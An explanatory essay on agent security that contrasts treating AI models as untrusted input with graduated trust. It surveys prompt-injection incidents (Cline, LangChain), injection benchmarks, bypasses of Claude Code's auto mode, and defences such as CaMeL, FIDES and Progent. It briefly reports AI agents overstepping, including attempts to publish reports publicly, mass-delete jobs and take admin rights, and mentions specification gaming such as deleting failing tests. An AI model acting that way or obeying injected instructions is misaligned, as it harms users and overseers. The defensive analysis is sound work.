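# Should software treat AI systems as untrusted components or as trusted collaborators?

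## What does it mean for software to trust a component?

A growing share of software contains an AI model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue the text it receives. With early chatbots, a person read the output and decided what to do with it. Developers now often connect the output to other programs, called tools, so that a line of text from the model can change a file, send a message or spend money. An AI model with tools attached in this way is an *agent*.

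Engineers who build software around an AI model must decide what the model's output may do before something else checks it, and they disagree about the answer. Some treat the output like data from an unknown, hostile source. Others give the model more freedom as its record or test results justify it. Both groups use the word "trust", which in engineering means that one part of a system depends on another, rather than a relation between people. Most of the engineering vocabulary for trust is decades older than these models.

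### A coding agent and a bug report

Suppose a company that publishes a photo editor uses a coding agent to handle bug reports. A user writes on the project's public issue tracker that the editor crashes whenever an exported file's name contains an accent. An ordinary program, which engineers often call the harness, runs the agent's model. The harness copies the report into the model's input, below the developers' instructions. The model replies with text, part of which gives the name of a tool and its arguments in an agreed format, such as "read file" and "export.py". This part is a *tool call*, a request by the agent to run a command, read data, send a message or change something. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. After a dozen rounds, the agent has searched the code, edited a function, run the tests and written a summary for the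 developer who will merge the change.

The software relies on the model at nearly every step. The model has to treat the bug report as a description of a fault and not as a set of instructions, open the relevant files but not the one containing passwords, and fix the crash without introducing a new vulnerability. It also has to summarize its work accurately, because a busy developer may read little else. The software relies on the model most when the agent runs commands. Coding tools usually ask permission before they read files outside the project, but *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) points out that a misdirected model can write and run a script that reads the forbidden file. It is very hard to block particular commands once a program may execute arbitrary ones.

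The bug report is *untrusted input* because an attacker may have written or influenced it, so the software has to check it before using it. A *trust boundary* is the line in a system where that sort of check belongs, and one runs between the public tracker and the harness. In a conventional program, this boundary would provide most of the protection. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) explains that desktop systems traditionally trust the code of their applications and guard against malicious data, while web applications depend on keeping code and data strictly apart. A language model has no rigorous way to keep them apart, because its instructions and the data it takes in are both text. A second trust boundary can therefore be drawn between the model's tool calls and the machine that carries them out. The two schools mostly disagree about whether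 to draw this second boundary and how strictly to enforce it.

The example is close to a real case. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, added an agent with broad privileges to sort the bug reports on their repository. *Clinejection*, by the researcher adnanthekhan, reports that anyone with a GitHub account could exploit the agent until 9 February 2026. Willison (2026) explains that the workflow that sorted reports shared a cache of software packages with the nightly workflow that built releases. A hijacked agent could plant something in the cache, the release workflow would load it, and the attacker could then steal the keys for publishing new versions.

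An anonymous attacker did publish an altered version that February. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, and did nothing more harmful. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline withdrew the release and revoked the publishing token the same day, and reported finding no evidence that user data had leaked.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a *trusted component* is a part of a system whose failure can break the system's security or correctness, whether or not it deserves that position. The shared cache made Cline's sorting agent a trusted component of the release process, even if nobody at Cline decided to trust it with releases. A component is *trustworthy* when there is good evidence that it will do what others rely on it to do. A cashier who steals from the till is trusted but not trustworthy. A component can also be trustworthy without being trusted, like a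 reliable clock that nothing depends on.

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a design guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. In the guide, trust is a belief, which people can hold without grounds, while trustworthiness is something a component has demonstrated. Two of its principles amount to different remedies for a gap between trust and trustworthiness. Under "minimal trusted elements", a system should have as few trusted components as practicable, partly because each one costs more to build and analyse. Under "commensurate trustworthiness", a component should be as trustworthy as the worst consequence of its failure requires.

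For the coding agent, the company can reduce how much it trusts the model by running it on a disposable copy of the code, with no passwords or network connection, so that a destructive command damages only the copy. The company can also measure the model's trustworthiness by testing the agent on a thousand old bug reports, some with hostile instructions planted in them, and raise it by switching to a better model if the agent does badly. Most real systems need some of both. Testing is hard, though. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, written by a security consultancy that attacks AI applications for its clients, warns that a model's behaviour is inconsistent across ranges of input and that engineers cannot easily measure it in advance for every kind of input.

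Reducing trust in one component also tends to increase trust in another. If an agent edits a disposable copy of a program, the edit still has to reach the real program, and the developer who approves it becomes the component whose failure matters. NIST quotes a half-joking maxim that nobody can destroy risk, only move it around. For example, in 2025 Anthropic supplied a ready-made container (a sealed-off environment for running programs) for its coding agent Claude Code, which by default switched off the agent's requests for permission. This default placed trust in the container rather than the model, and *Agentic AI and Security* considers that trust a little too high.

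### The classical principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which come up constantly in arguments about agents. One is *least privilege*, the rule that a component gets only the access its current task needs. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards. Under this rule, an agent that sorts bug reports would have no direct or indirect access to the publishing keys.

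*Complete mediation* requires software to check authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary even of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority might have changed. Under this principle, software must check an agent's eleventh command even if the first ten were harmless.

A *reference monitor*, an idea from James P. Anderson's 1972 report, is a mechanism that checks every access against a policy. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, impossible for any program to bypass, and open to verification that it works in all cases, which in practice means it must be small. A language model with billions of parameters is too large to meet the last requirement.

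A *confused deputy* is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true" story behind the name. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write in its home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to keep them apart. The coding agent is in much the same position, because it has the company's permissions and its input includes a stranger's text.

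*Zero trust* is newer and has the most misleading name. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, assumes that an attacker is already inside the network, so a program isn't trusted just because it is on the company's own network, and a successful login does not make every later request valid. The system decides on each request separately and grants only the access needed. Its decision may depend on how confidently it has identified the requester, the state of their device, or the time and place of the request. Software can still rely on a component under zero trust, as long as that trust is re-examined.

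These principles govern authority, meaning who may do what and on whose behalf. They are much less useful for judging whether a permitted act is a good one. The coding agent is authorized to edit the export function, so a bad edit to it would pass every authority check.

### Four reasons to distrust a model

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked for public comments on the security of AI agents. Its Federal Register notice (2026) distinguishes three risks: attacks through data, whether during training or in use; backdoors deliberately planted in the model; and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. Ordinary errors can also do damage, even without an attacker or a wrong objective. Designers can conveniently group these risks into four kinds: the model makes mistakes, its input can hijack it, its learned behavior can exceed or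 oppose what the user asked, and someone may have tampered with it in training or delivery. The grouping matters because a safeguard that works well against one kind can be useless against another.

Mistakes are the most familiar risk of using an AI agent. For example, an agent may misread an error message and rewrite a function that was fine. A test suite is the usual safeguard, and it works reasonably well because a bad edit will often make a test fail. But it doesn't protect against a bug report that contains an instruction to post the company's private keys on a public website, because all the tests would still pass if the agent posted them.

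That report is a case of *prompt injection*, text placed in material a model reads in order to make it follow an attacker's instructions. NIST calls it agent hijacking when it causes an agent to take a harmful action. The company could shut out strangers by letting the agent read only reports written by its own staff, but this would not change what the model learned in training. Training rewarded the model for scoring well on some measure, and it may have learned ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. Such a model might delete failing tests when told to make them pass. This is usually called *specification gaming*, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. NIST stressed in announcing its request for comments that specification gaming can harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

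Developers look for this sort of conduct by testing a model before release and training it further. Those tests can miss tampering. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, so a test without the trigger will probably show a normal model. An attacker might also alter the model's files after testing, on their way to the company that uses them. A digital signature lets the company detect this by checking that the files are the ones the developer released, but it doesn't reduce the model's own mistakes, such as misreading error messages.

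Limits on access, by contrast, work regardless of what causes the failure. If the publishing keys are not on the machine and the agent has no way to reach them, neither a blunder nor a backdoor can leak them. This is a large part of why security engineers like these limits. But they cannot protect what the agent needs for its task, such as the code a coding agent works on. A container also does not stop a malicious bug report from reaching the model inside it. If the container holds a password file and has an open network connection, the report could still trick the agent into sending the passwords to an attacker.

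### The two stances

NCC Group gives a full statement of the distrustful stance. On this view, a model deserves no more trust than the author of the least trusted thing it has read. If it has read a public forum, it may do only what a member of that forum could do. Its permissions must therefore shrink whenever untrusted material enters its input. Where a designer cannot keep that material away from powerful tools, a person must confirm each change before it takes effect. The main strength of this approach is that nobody has to predict what the model will do. The running example shows the drawback. Users can write bug reports but cannot edit the company's code, so an agent that has read a report cannot do its job of editing the code until a person approves.

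People who would rather treat the model as a collaborator point out that fixing a bug takes a chain of small decisions, each depending on the result of the last, and that no one can list in advance which commands will be reasonable. A system that stops at each one loses most of the agent's usefulness. They also hope the model will notice odd instructions, admit when it is unsure, and stop before a step it cannot undo. Anthropic's response to CAISI's request listed models built to "pause before high-impact actions" alongside approval of the agent's plans and adjustable permissions for its tools. So a developer that asks its models to use judgement can still want controls outside them. Some people go to the extreme of letting an agent run whatever it chooses on a machine full of passwords, but serious advocates of collaboration do not recommend this.

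NCC Group compares a language model to an overenthusiastic, overconfident intern whom no sensible firm would put in charge of payments. The comparison is good, but it leaves out that interns who do well usually get more to do. A design called *graduated trust* treats AI systems similarly, expanding or reducing their permissions in defined steps as evidence about them accumulates. Each step is a *trust level*, which defines what the system may do without prior approval. The coding agent might start by reading code and commenting on reports. After reviewers have accepted a few hundred of its repairs, it might edit files on a separate branch, and later merge small documentation corrections by itself. A serious failure would move it back to a lower level.

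Such a scheme gives the model some discretion but not full discretion, and it is compatible with zero trust because a reference monitor can still check every tool call at every level. It requires evidence about the right kind of failure. The company can learn a fair amount about how often the agent makes mistakes from several hundred good repairs to honestly reported bugs, but rather little about what the agent will do with a report written to hijack it.

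## Why treat a model's output like hostile external input?

The distrustful stance starts from the bug report that a stranger writes in order to hijack the coding agent. Its supporters usually give some version of this argument:

1. The model reads text that strangers can write.
2. The model has no reliable internal boundary between instructions and data.
3. Strangers can therefore shape the model's output.
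4. Software should therefore give that output the checks it would give a stranger's input.

The case for treating a model's output as hostile input rests on two premises: someone else may have steered the model, and the software receiving its output cannot detect this. The case holds even if the model is not malicious and rarely goes wrong.

Models read text written by strangers. An email assistant reads whatever arrives, and a research agent reads web pages. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, says that an instruction that gets into an agent's long-term memory can affect every later session. Attackers do plant instructions in text that agents read. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026) describes July 2026 research in which the security company Zscaler found two live campaigns aimed at coding agents. Four of the 26 models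 Zscaler tested made payments to attackers' accounts after reading hidden instructions on malicious websites.

In *Principles for coding securely with LLMs*, Goedecke advises developers to design each tool as if anyone who can add text to the model's input had full control of the tool. This advice depends on the idea that software should judge a request by who could have caused it. Suppose a chat assistant can look up a user's past messages. If the tool accepts a user ID as an argument, an attacker may get the model to supply someone else's ID. In Goedecke's design, the tool takes no such argument because ordinary code has already tied it to the logged-in user. A hijacked model can then fetch only that user's messages.

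### A calculator that ran any program

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications around language models. Early versions included a component called llm_math, which answered math questions written in plain English, such as what the first six Fibonacci numbers add up to. The component put the question into a template and sent it to the model. The model replied with a short piece of Python code, and the component ran the code and returned the result.

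NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* traces the flaw to a misplaced trust boundary. The design relied on the template to keep the model to arithmetic, but the user's words shaped the code, and the interpreter would run any Python. The real trust boundary therefore lay between the model and the interpreter, where LangChain had no check. Anyone who could type a question could run their own program on the machine that hosted the application.

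A member of the public reported the problem on LangChain's issue tracker on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested an official vulnerability number at the end of March because LangChain had not yet dealt with the problem. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists every version up to 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA's researchers found the same pattern in two other LangChain components, one that called web services and one that queried databases. LangChain later moved all three components out of its core library.

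Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* describes a second flaw in the calculator. The calculator passed the model's formula to numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. Numexpr ran unchecked text as Python, although it looks much safer than a general interpreter. Its developers fixed the flaw by rejecting expressions that contain certain dangerous characters.

These are old cases with an old model, and a current model would probably be harder to steer, but the interpreter would still have run whatever it received. NVIDIA's later advice still lists running model-written code without enough isolation among the most serious faults its testers keep finding. It recommends that software identify the intended operation from the model's output and match it to a fixed list of permitted functions, or run the code in a sealed environment. A fixed list works for a calculator, which needs only a few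 operations, but much less well for a coding agent, whose job is to write new code.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Engineers have dealt with confusion between data and instructions before. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website builds a command by pasting in whatever name a customer types. A customer can type characters that end the name early, then add their own command, which the database will run. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old, and a good defense is the parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database parses the command without the name, so nothing in the name can become a command.

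In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The paper argues that language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A developer can put labels around a bug report to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them. David C thinks labels can make attacks harder, and notes that researchers are also training models to put the developer's instructions first, but neither method creates a boundary that the model has to obey. Filters that look for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

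David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". An engineer could repair Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, by having it open the user's debugging file with the user's permissions and its own statistics file with its own, because the compiler can tell which file name came from the user. A model's tool call, by contrast, carries no record of what prompted it. If the coding agent asks to read a password file, nothing in the request shows whether it came from the developers' instructions or the stranger's report. Some architectures try to keep that record outside the model.

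In the NCSC paper, David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. He would therefore put most of the effort into ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and would log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. Buyers should be wary of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. An agent that reads email from the public and can also make unlimited payments would be an obvious example.

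This reasoning shows that a guarantee is missing, but not how often a model will be fooled. People also take in instructions and data through the same senses, yet an experienced clerk rarely obeys an order that a stranger has slipped into a letter. A model might learn to be just as hard to fool, and David C says only that developers may never fully solve the problem. Whether the boundary is reliable enough for a given purpose therefore depends partly on what experiments show.

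Even a perfect boundary would leave the coding agent open to attack. The company wants the agent to act on bug reports, so the stranger's text legitimately determines some of what the agent does. An attacker can present a harmful change as part of the fix. This may be one reason malicious bug reports succeed so often in tests. Vaughan (2026) reports a July 2026 benchmark in which 66.5% of them got past every safeguard, over 4,176 runs against three widely used coding agents.

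### What OWASP tells developers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose lists of common vulnerabilities many auditors use as a baseline. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* tells developers to "treat the model as any other user" and to validate its responses before passing them to other software. The right safeguard depends on where the output goes next. If a browser will display it, the software should convert any characters the browser might run as code into ones it will only display. If the output contains values for a database, the software should put them into a parameterized query. This standard defense against SQL injection also works on model output, but it can't stop a stranger's text from manipulating the model.

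OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for language model applications on 3 August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth even though the entry now covers more. It now includes programs that automatically fetch images or other material named in a model's output, since the web address they request can carry private data to an attacker. Invicti, a security vendor, thinks the entry fell because the other risks had become more urgent. Prompt injection stayed first, and OWASP tells developers to build systems in which "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks".

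For the first time, OWASP also checked its members' opinions against recorded incidents, collecting 7,714 and classifying 6,639 of them. The members' vote made up three-quarters of each ranking and the incident record one-quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Its first place therefore rests mainly on practitioners' judgement. OWASP's explanation for the low count is that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the counts would look the same if attackers seldom tried it or victims seldom worked out what had happened.

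### How often injection succeeds now

Most defences with reported attack success rates near zero in 2025 failed once attackers adapted to them. The best evidence of improvement since then is a July 2026 evaluation by Trajectory Labs, a testing company. Anthropic commissioned it and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

In auto mode, a separate model called an *action classifier* allows or blocks each proposed tool call, replacing most requests for a person's permission. Auto mode also scans incoming material for signs of injection. Trajectory Labs compared auto mode with Auto-review, a mode of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and each one included hostile instructions in something the agent would read. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible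 harm outside a test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. They also ran the models with these safeguards switched off.

| Models | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% (none of 720) |
| Anthropic's latest models | Safeguards off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguards off | 19.03% |

The results with the safeguards off are more surprising. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models ignored nearly all the planted instructions unaided, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch, so the evaluation provides little evidence about auto mode's classifier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

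Even after zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. This follows from a standard rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, after *n* independent attempts without a success. But ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%.

Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try repeatedly, and filing a bug report costs nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.09% per attempt, an attacker has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

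These figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in its results, so it had not adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode. Anthropic discloses this and two other limits. The testers used their own browser connection, without the protections in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

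An adapted attack appeared within weeks. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays a report by the prompt injection researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack that got past auto mode in about 80% of tries. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the range as 60–80% and notes that each figure comes from only five runs. Rehberger does not offer these figures as a general success rate, but five runs are enough to show that this attack's rate is well above zero. An attack with a 1-in-200 success rate would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in three of five runs.

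Rehberger's result is compatible with the zero because Trajectory Labs measured how a fixed set of attacks performed on average, while Rehberger looked for one that worked, as a real attacker would. The newer evidence is therefore consistent with the claim that strangers can shape a model's output, although an ordinary, unadapted attack will now seldom succeed against the best models. That improvement is useful where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, but it is much less reassuring where one successful attack could empty an account, because some attackers will be patient and skilled.

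### Where the argument overreaches

The argument assumes that outsiders can contribute to the model's input, which isn't always true. If an agent has read only its developers' instructions, an employee's request and code that the company wrote itself, nobody has hijacked it through its input. NVIDIA recommends treating everything a model produces as potentially malicious, but the four steps don't justify going that far. They better support NVIDIA's narrower rule, which, like NCC Group's, limits the agent to the privileges of the least privileged contributor to its input. If every contributor is an employee with access to the code, the agent may have that access too. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, since most companies' code includes packages that outsiders wrote.

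Defenders of strict checks can reply that a model needs no attacker to do damage. Goedecke imagines an agent that is struggling to make someone's work notes available on all their devices, and that finally puts the person's entire file system on a public server. Anthropic describes three real cases from its own offices, none of which involved an attacker as far as its account goes:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
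- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.
- When an employee asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

Auto mode blocked all three. Anthropic chose them as examples of its classifier succeeding, so they illustrate a kind of failure but don't show how common it is. OWASP's incident record gives a rough idea of how common ordinary error is. Misinformation, meaning wrong output that somebody or something acts on, ranks near the top in the recorded incidents, although OWASP's members voted it near the bottom. Willison worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage, but the record is a reason not to neglect accidents.

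Mistakes and overreach do justify checks, as the reply says, but not the same checks as a stranger's input, because most defences against such input examine its form. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and files a critical ticket about a vulnerability that doesn't exist. The ticket would pass any format check, and an engineer might spend three hours looking for the fault. Similarly, a database command that deletes every table can be valid SQL. Respan explains that OWASP's new edition reflects this difference by listing the unsafe use of output separately from incorrect output.

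A check for wrong output has to compare the output with what the user asked for. In the billing request, the administrative role was real, the request for it was presumably well formed, and the employee may even have had the authority to grant it. The software could recognize the mistake only by comparing the role with the permission the employee had asked for, which was to read the bills.

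## How is software built around a model it does not trust?

Goedecke's message-lookup tool and NVIDIA's fixed list of functions both use ordinary code to limit what a hijacked model can do, so nobody has to detect the hijacking. Researchers have since extended this principle to whole agents. Their designs differ mainly in what the model may read before it acts, and nearly all of them rule out some useful tasks to protect against untrusted text.

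An email assistant shows the differences. Suppose an architect has an assistant with tools to read incoming email, search her private files and send replies. She tells it to answer her new emails, one of which is from a stranger who claims to be a client's new lawyer and asks for the client's signed contract. A gullible model would find the contract and send it. An honest lawyer might have written the same words, so no filter could determine from the text alone whether the request is genuine.

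In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so they describe narrower agents that come closer to meeting it.

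### Restricting what the model can ask for

The mildest design leaves the agent as it is and restricts its tool calls. The harness accepts a call only if it names a tool from a fixed list and its arguments have the right type. An allowlist, a list of permitted values, can then restrict particular arguments. For example, if the assistant may write only to people in the architect's address book, the harness blocks any message to the stranger.

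The strict format alone does little to protect the contract, because a call that attaches it is well formed. The protection comes from the allowlist, which has gaps. An attacker who has taken over a client's mailbox writes from a permitted address. Other attackers may not want the contract. Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that an assistant that can write only to colleagues could still send one of them a request to approve something sensitive or ignore an alert. The allowlist also limits everyday use, since the assistant can't answer anyone new, and for an architect that includes most prospective clients.

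The *action-selector* pattern goes much further. The model reads the user's request and picks from a set of actions that the developers wrote in advance, and the results of those actions never go back into the model. The architect could type "send the harbor contract to my own lawyer", and the model would pick a prepared action and fill in the file and the saved contact. The stranger's email cannot hijack the model because the model never sees it. For the same reason, the assistant can't tell her what the stranger wants or draft a reply. The pattern suits a shop's customer service bot that links people to their last order or the password page, but it rules out most of what people want from an email assistant.

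### Planning before reading

In *plan-then-execute*, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. For the architect's request, the plan might be to fetch the new emails, draft a reply to each and send each reply to its sender. The plan doesn't include searching for files or attaching them, so the software will not add those steps to send the contract, however persuasive the stranger's message is.

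The message can still affect the contents of the steps already in the plan. Suppose the architect had asked for answers "based on my project files". The plan would then include a file search, and the stranger's text could influence what the assistant searched for and what it wrote in its reply to the stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attack like this in which the assistant hides the stolen information in characters that don't show on screen, so even a careful user might approve the email. They also warn that steps that look harmless can do harm in combination. An agent that has committed to using only the commands for finding and moving files could still move a sensitive file to a public network drive.

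A variant called *code-then-execute* replaces the list with a short program that can include loops and conditions. This helps with requests such as emailing all of one's regular collaborators about a vacation, where the number of emails isn't known in advance. Neither version works well when one result determines what to do next, as it usually does for the coding agent.

### Two models and a controller

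Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's instructions and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them under variable names. The stranger's email would go through the system like this:

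1. The privileged model requests the new emails. The controller fetches them and stores the stranger's message as EMAIL1.
2. The privileged model requests a reply to EMAIL1. The controller gives the message to the quarantined model, which writes a draft.
3. The controller stores the draft as REPLY1 and tells the privileged model only that it exists.
4. The privileged model requests that REPLY1 go to the sender of EMAIL1, and the controller fills in the text and sends it.

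Only the quarantined model receives the request for the contract, and it can't open the file. At worst, it writes a bad reply, which may contain private material if the controller has given it any to draw on.

Keeping the models apart also doesn't protect the arguments of a tool call. Suppose the architect believes the stranger and says, "Send the contract to the address our client gives in his latest email." The privileged model makes the right plan and has the quarantined model extract the address. If an attacker has planted text in that email, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the contract there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents this. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. The program that runs the plan tags every value with its sources and permitted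 readers, and a policy checks those tags before each tool call. For example, a policy could allow the contract to be sent only to an address that came from the architect or her address book.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and feared that one careless feature could pass untrusted text to the privileged model and undo the protection. The design also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request. CaMeL's measured drawbacks are moderate, though. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites its published result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack settings. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended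 agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens, but no attack within its threat model succeeded.

### Labels that travel with the data

The tags in CaMeL are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software marks data and tracks the marks as the data moves. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), makes the technique more flexible. It gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether untrusted sources influenced the data, and is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

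When software derives something from several pieces of data, it joins their labels. The result is untrusted if any ingredient is untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. For integrity labels *i* and sets of readers *R*, the rule is:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (U if either *i* is U, otherwise T; *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

In the architect's case, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
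|---|---|---|
| Architect's instruction | T | anyone |
| Stranger's email | U | architect, stranger |
| Contract | T | architect, client |
| Anything derived from all three | U | architect |

Nobody can say precisely which part of a model's input shaped its output, so the output gets the joined label of everything the model has read. Before a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One basic rule allows a consequential action only if its label is T. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. If the model has read all three items and tries to send the stranger the contract, the call breaks both rules.

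The joining rule also blocks legitimate actions. After reading the stranger's email, the assistant could not send the client his own contract, because the client isn't a permitted reader of that email and the action is now untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem with Willison's variables. When a tool returns data that would worsen the label on the planning model's input, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A quarantined model can draft the reply, and the policy can allow an untrusted message body as long as the decision to send and the choice of recipient are trusted.

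Some requests require the planner to learn something about the email. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model and limit the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A policy may then accept the answer despite its untrusted origin, because a yes or no gives the stranger only one bit of influence. Costa and colleagues consider a prompt injection through a single bit unlikely, which seems right for smuggling in new instructions. But one bit can be enough if the plan already contains a harmful branch. If the planner checks whether the email requests a document and sends the document whenever the answer is yes, the stranger decides whether it is sent. Only the rule about permitted readers would then protect the contract.

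### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack whose author knows which tools the agent has. A basic agent without label checks fell for 152 injections, not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES with its checks switched off fell for 21. With the checks on, no real attack succeeded against either design. The basic agent's protection came at a severe price in completed tasks, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. These are the completion rates without any attack:

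| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of its tasks and FIDES about 50%. Even with its security checks off, FIDES completed only about 61%, because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. So about 24 of the 34 lost points came from the model's trouble with hidden data rather than from the security rules. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably do better.

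A better model can't complete the tasks that the policy is meant to block. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right actions depended on what the agent found in the data. Many banking tasks, for example, required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the labels exist to prevent. Only 5% of the workplace tasks depended on the data in this way, which supports the view of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that an email assistant seldom needs to take new instructions from emails.

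The perfect security score depends on data being correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave a clean test, but a company can't label data this way if it doesn't know which data attackers will use. Someone has to decide whether to trust a shared folder or a supplier's invoice, and Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

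### Rules for each tool call

Another approach limits the agent to what its task needs, regardless of where data came from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle of least privilege to individual tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow a message only if the recipient is Alice. Forbidding rules take precedence, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message and can continue with the rest of its task.

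Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's instruction before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the architect, the first policy might allow only reading the new emails. Once the assistant knows who wrote them, the model can propose an update that allows replies to those people. The stranger could exploit this step, with text that might persuade the model to also allow a file search and an attachment.

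Progent checks each policy update with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver tests whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed. An update that passes takes effect automatically. Any other update requires approval, so a fooled model can't expand the agent's permissions on its own. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

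Progent cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion of the policy automatically, as a careless user might, so user refusals can't explain the result. The initial policy, written before the agent had read anything, lowered the rate to 2.5% on its own.

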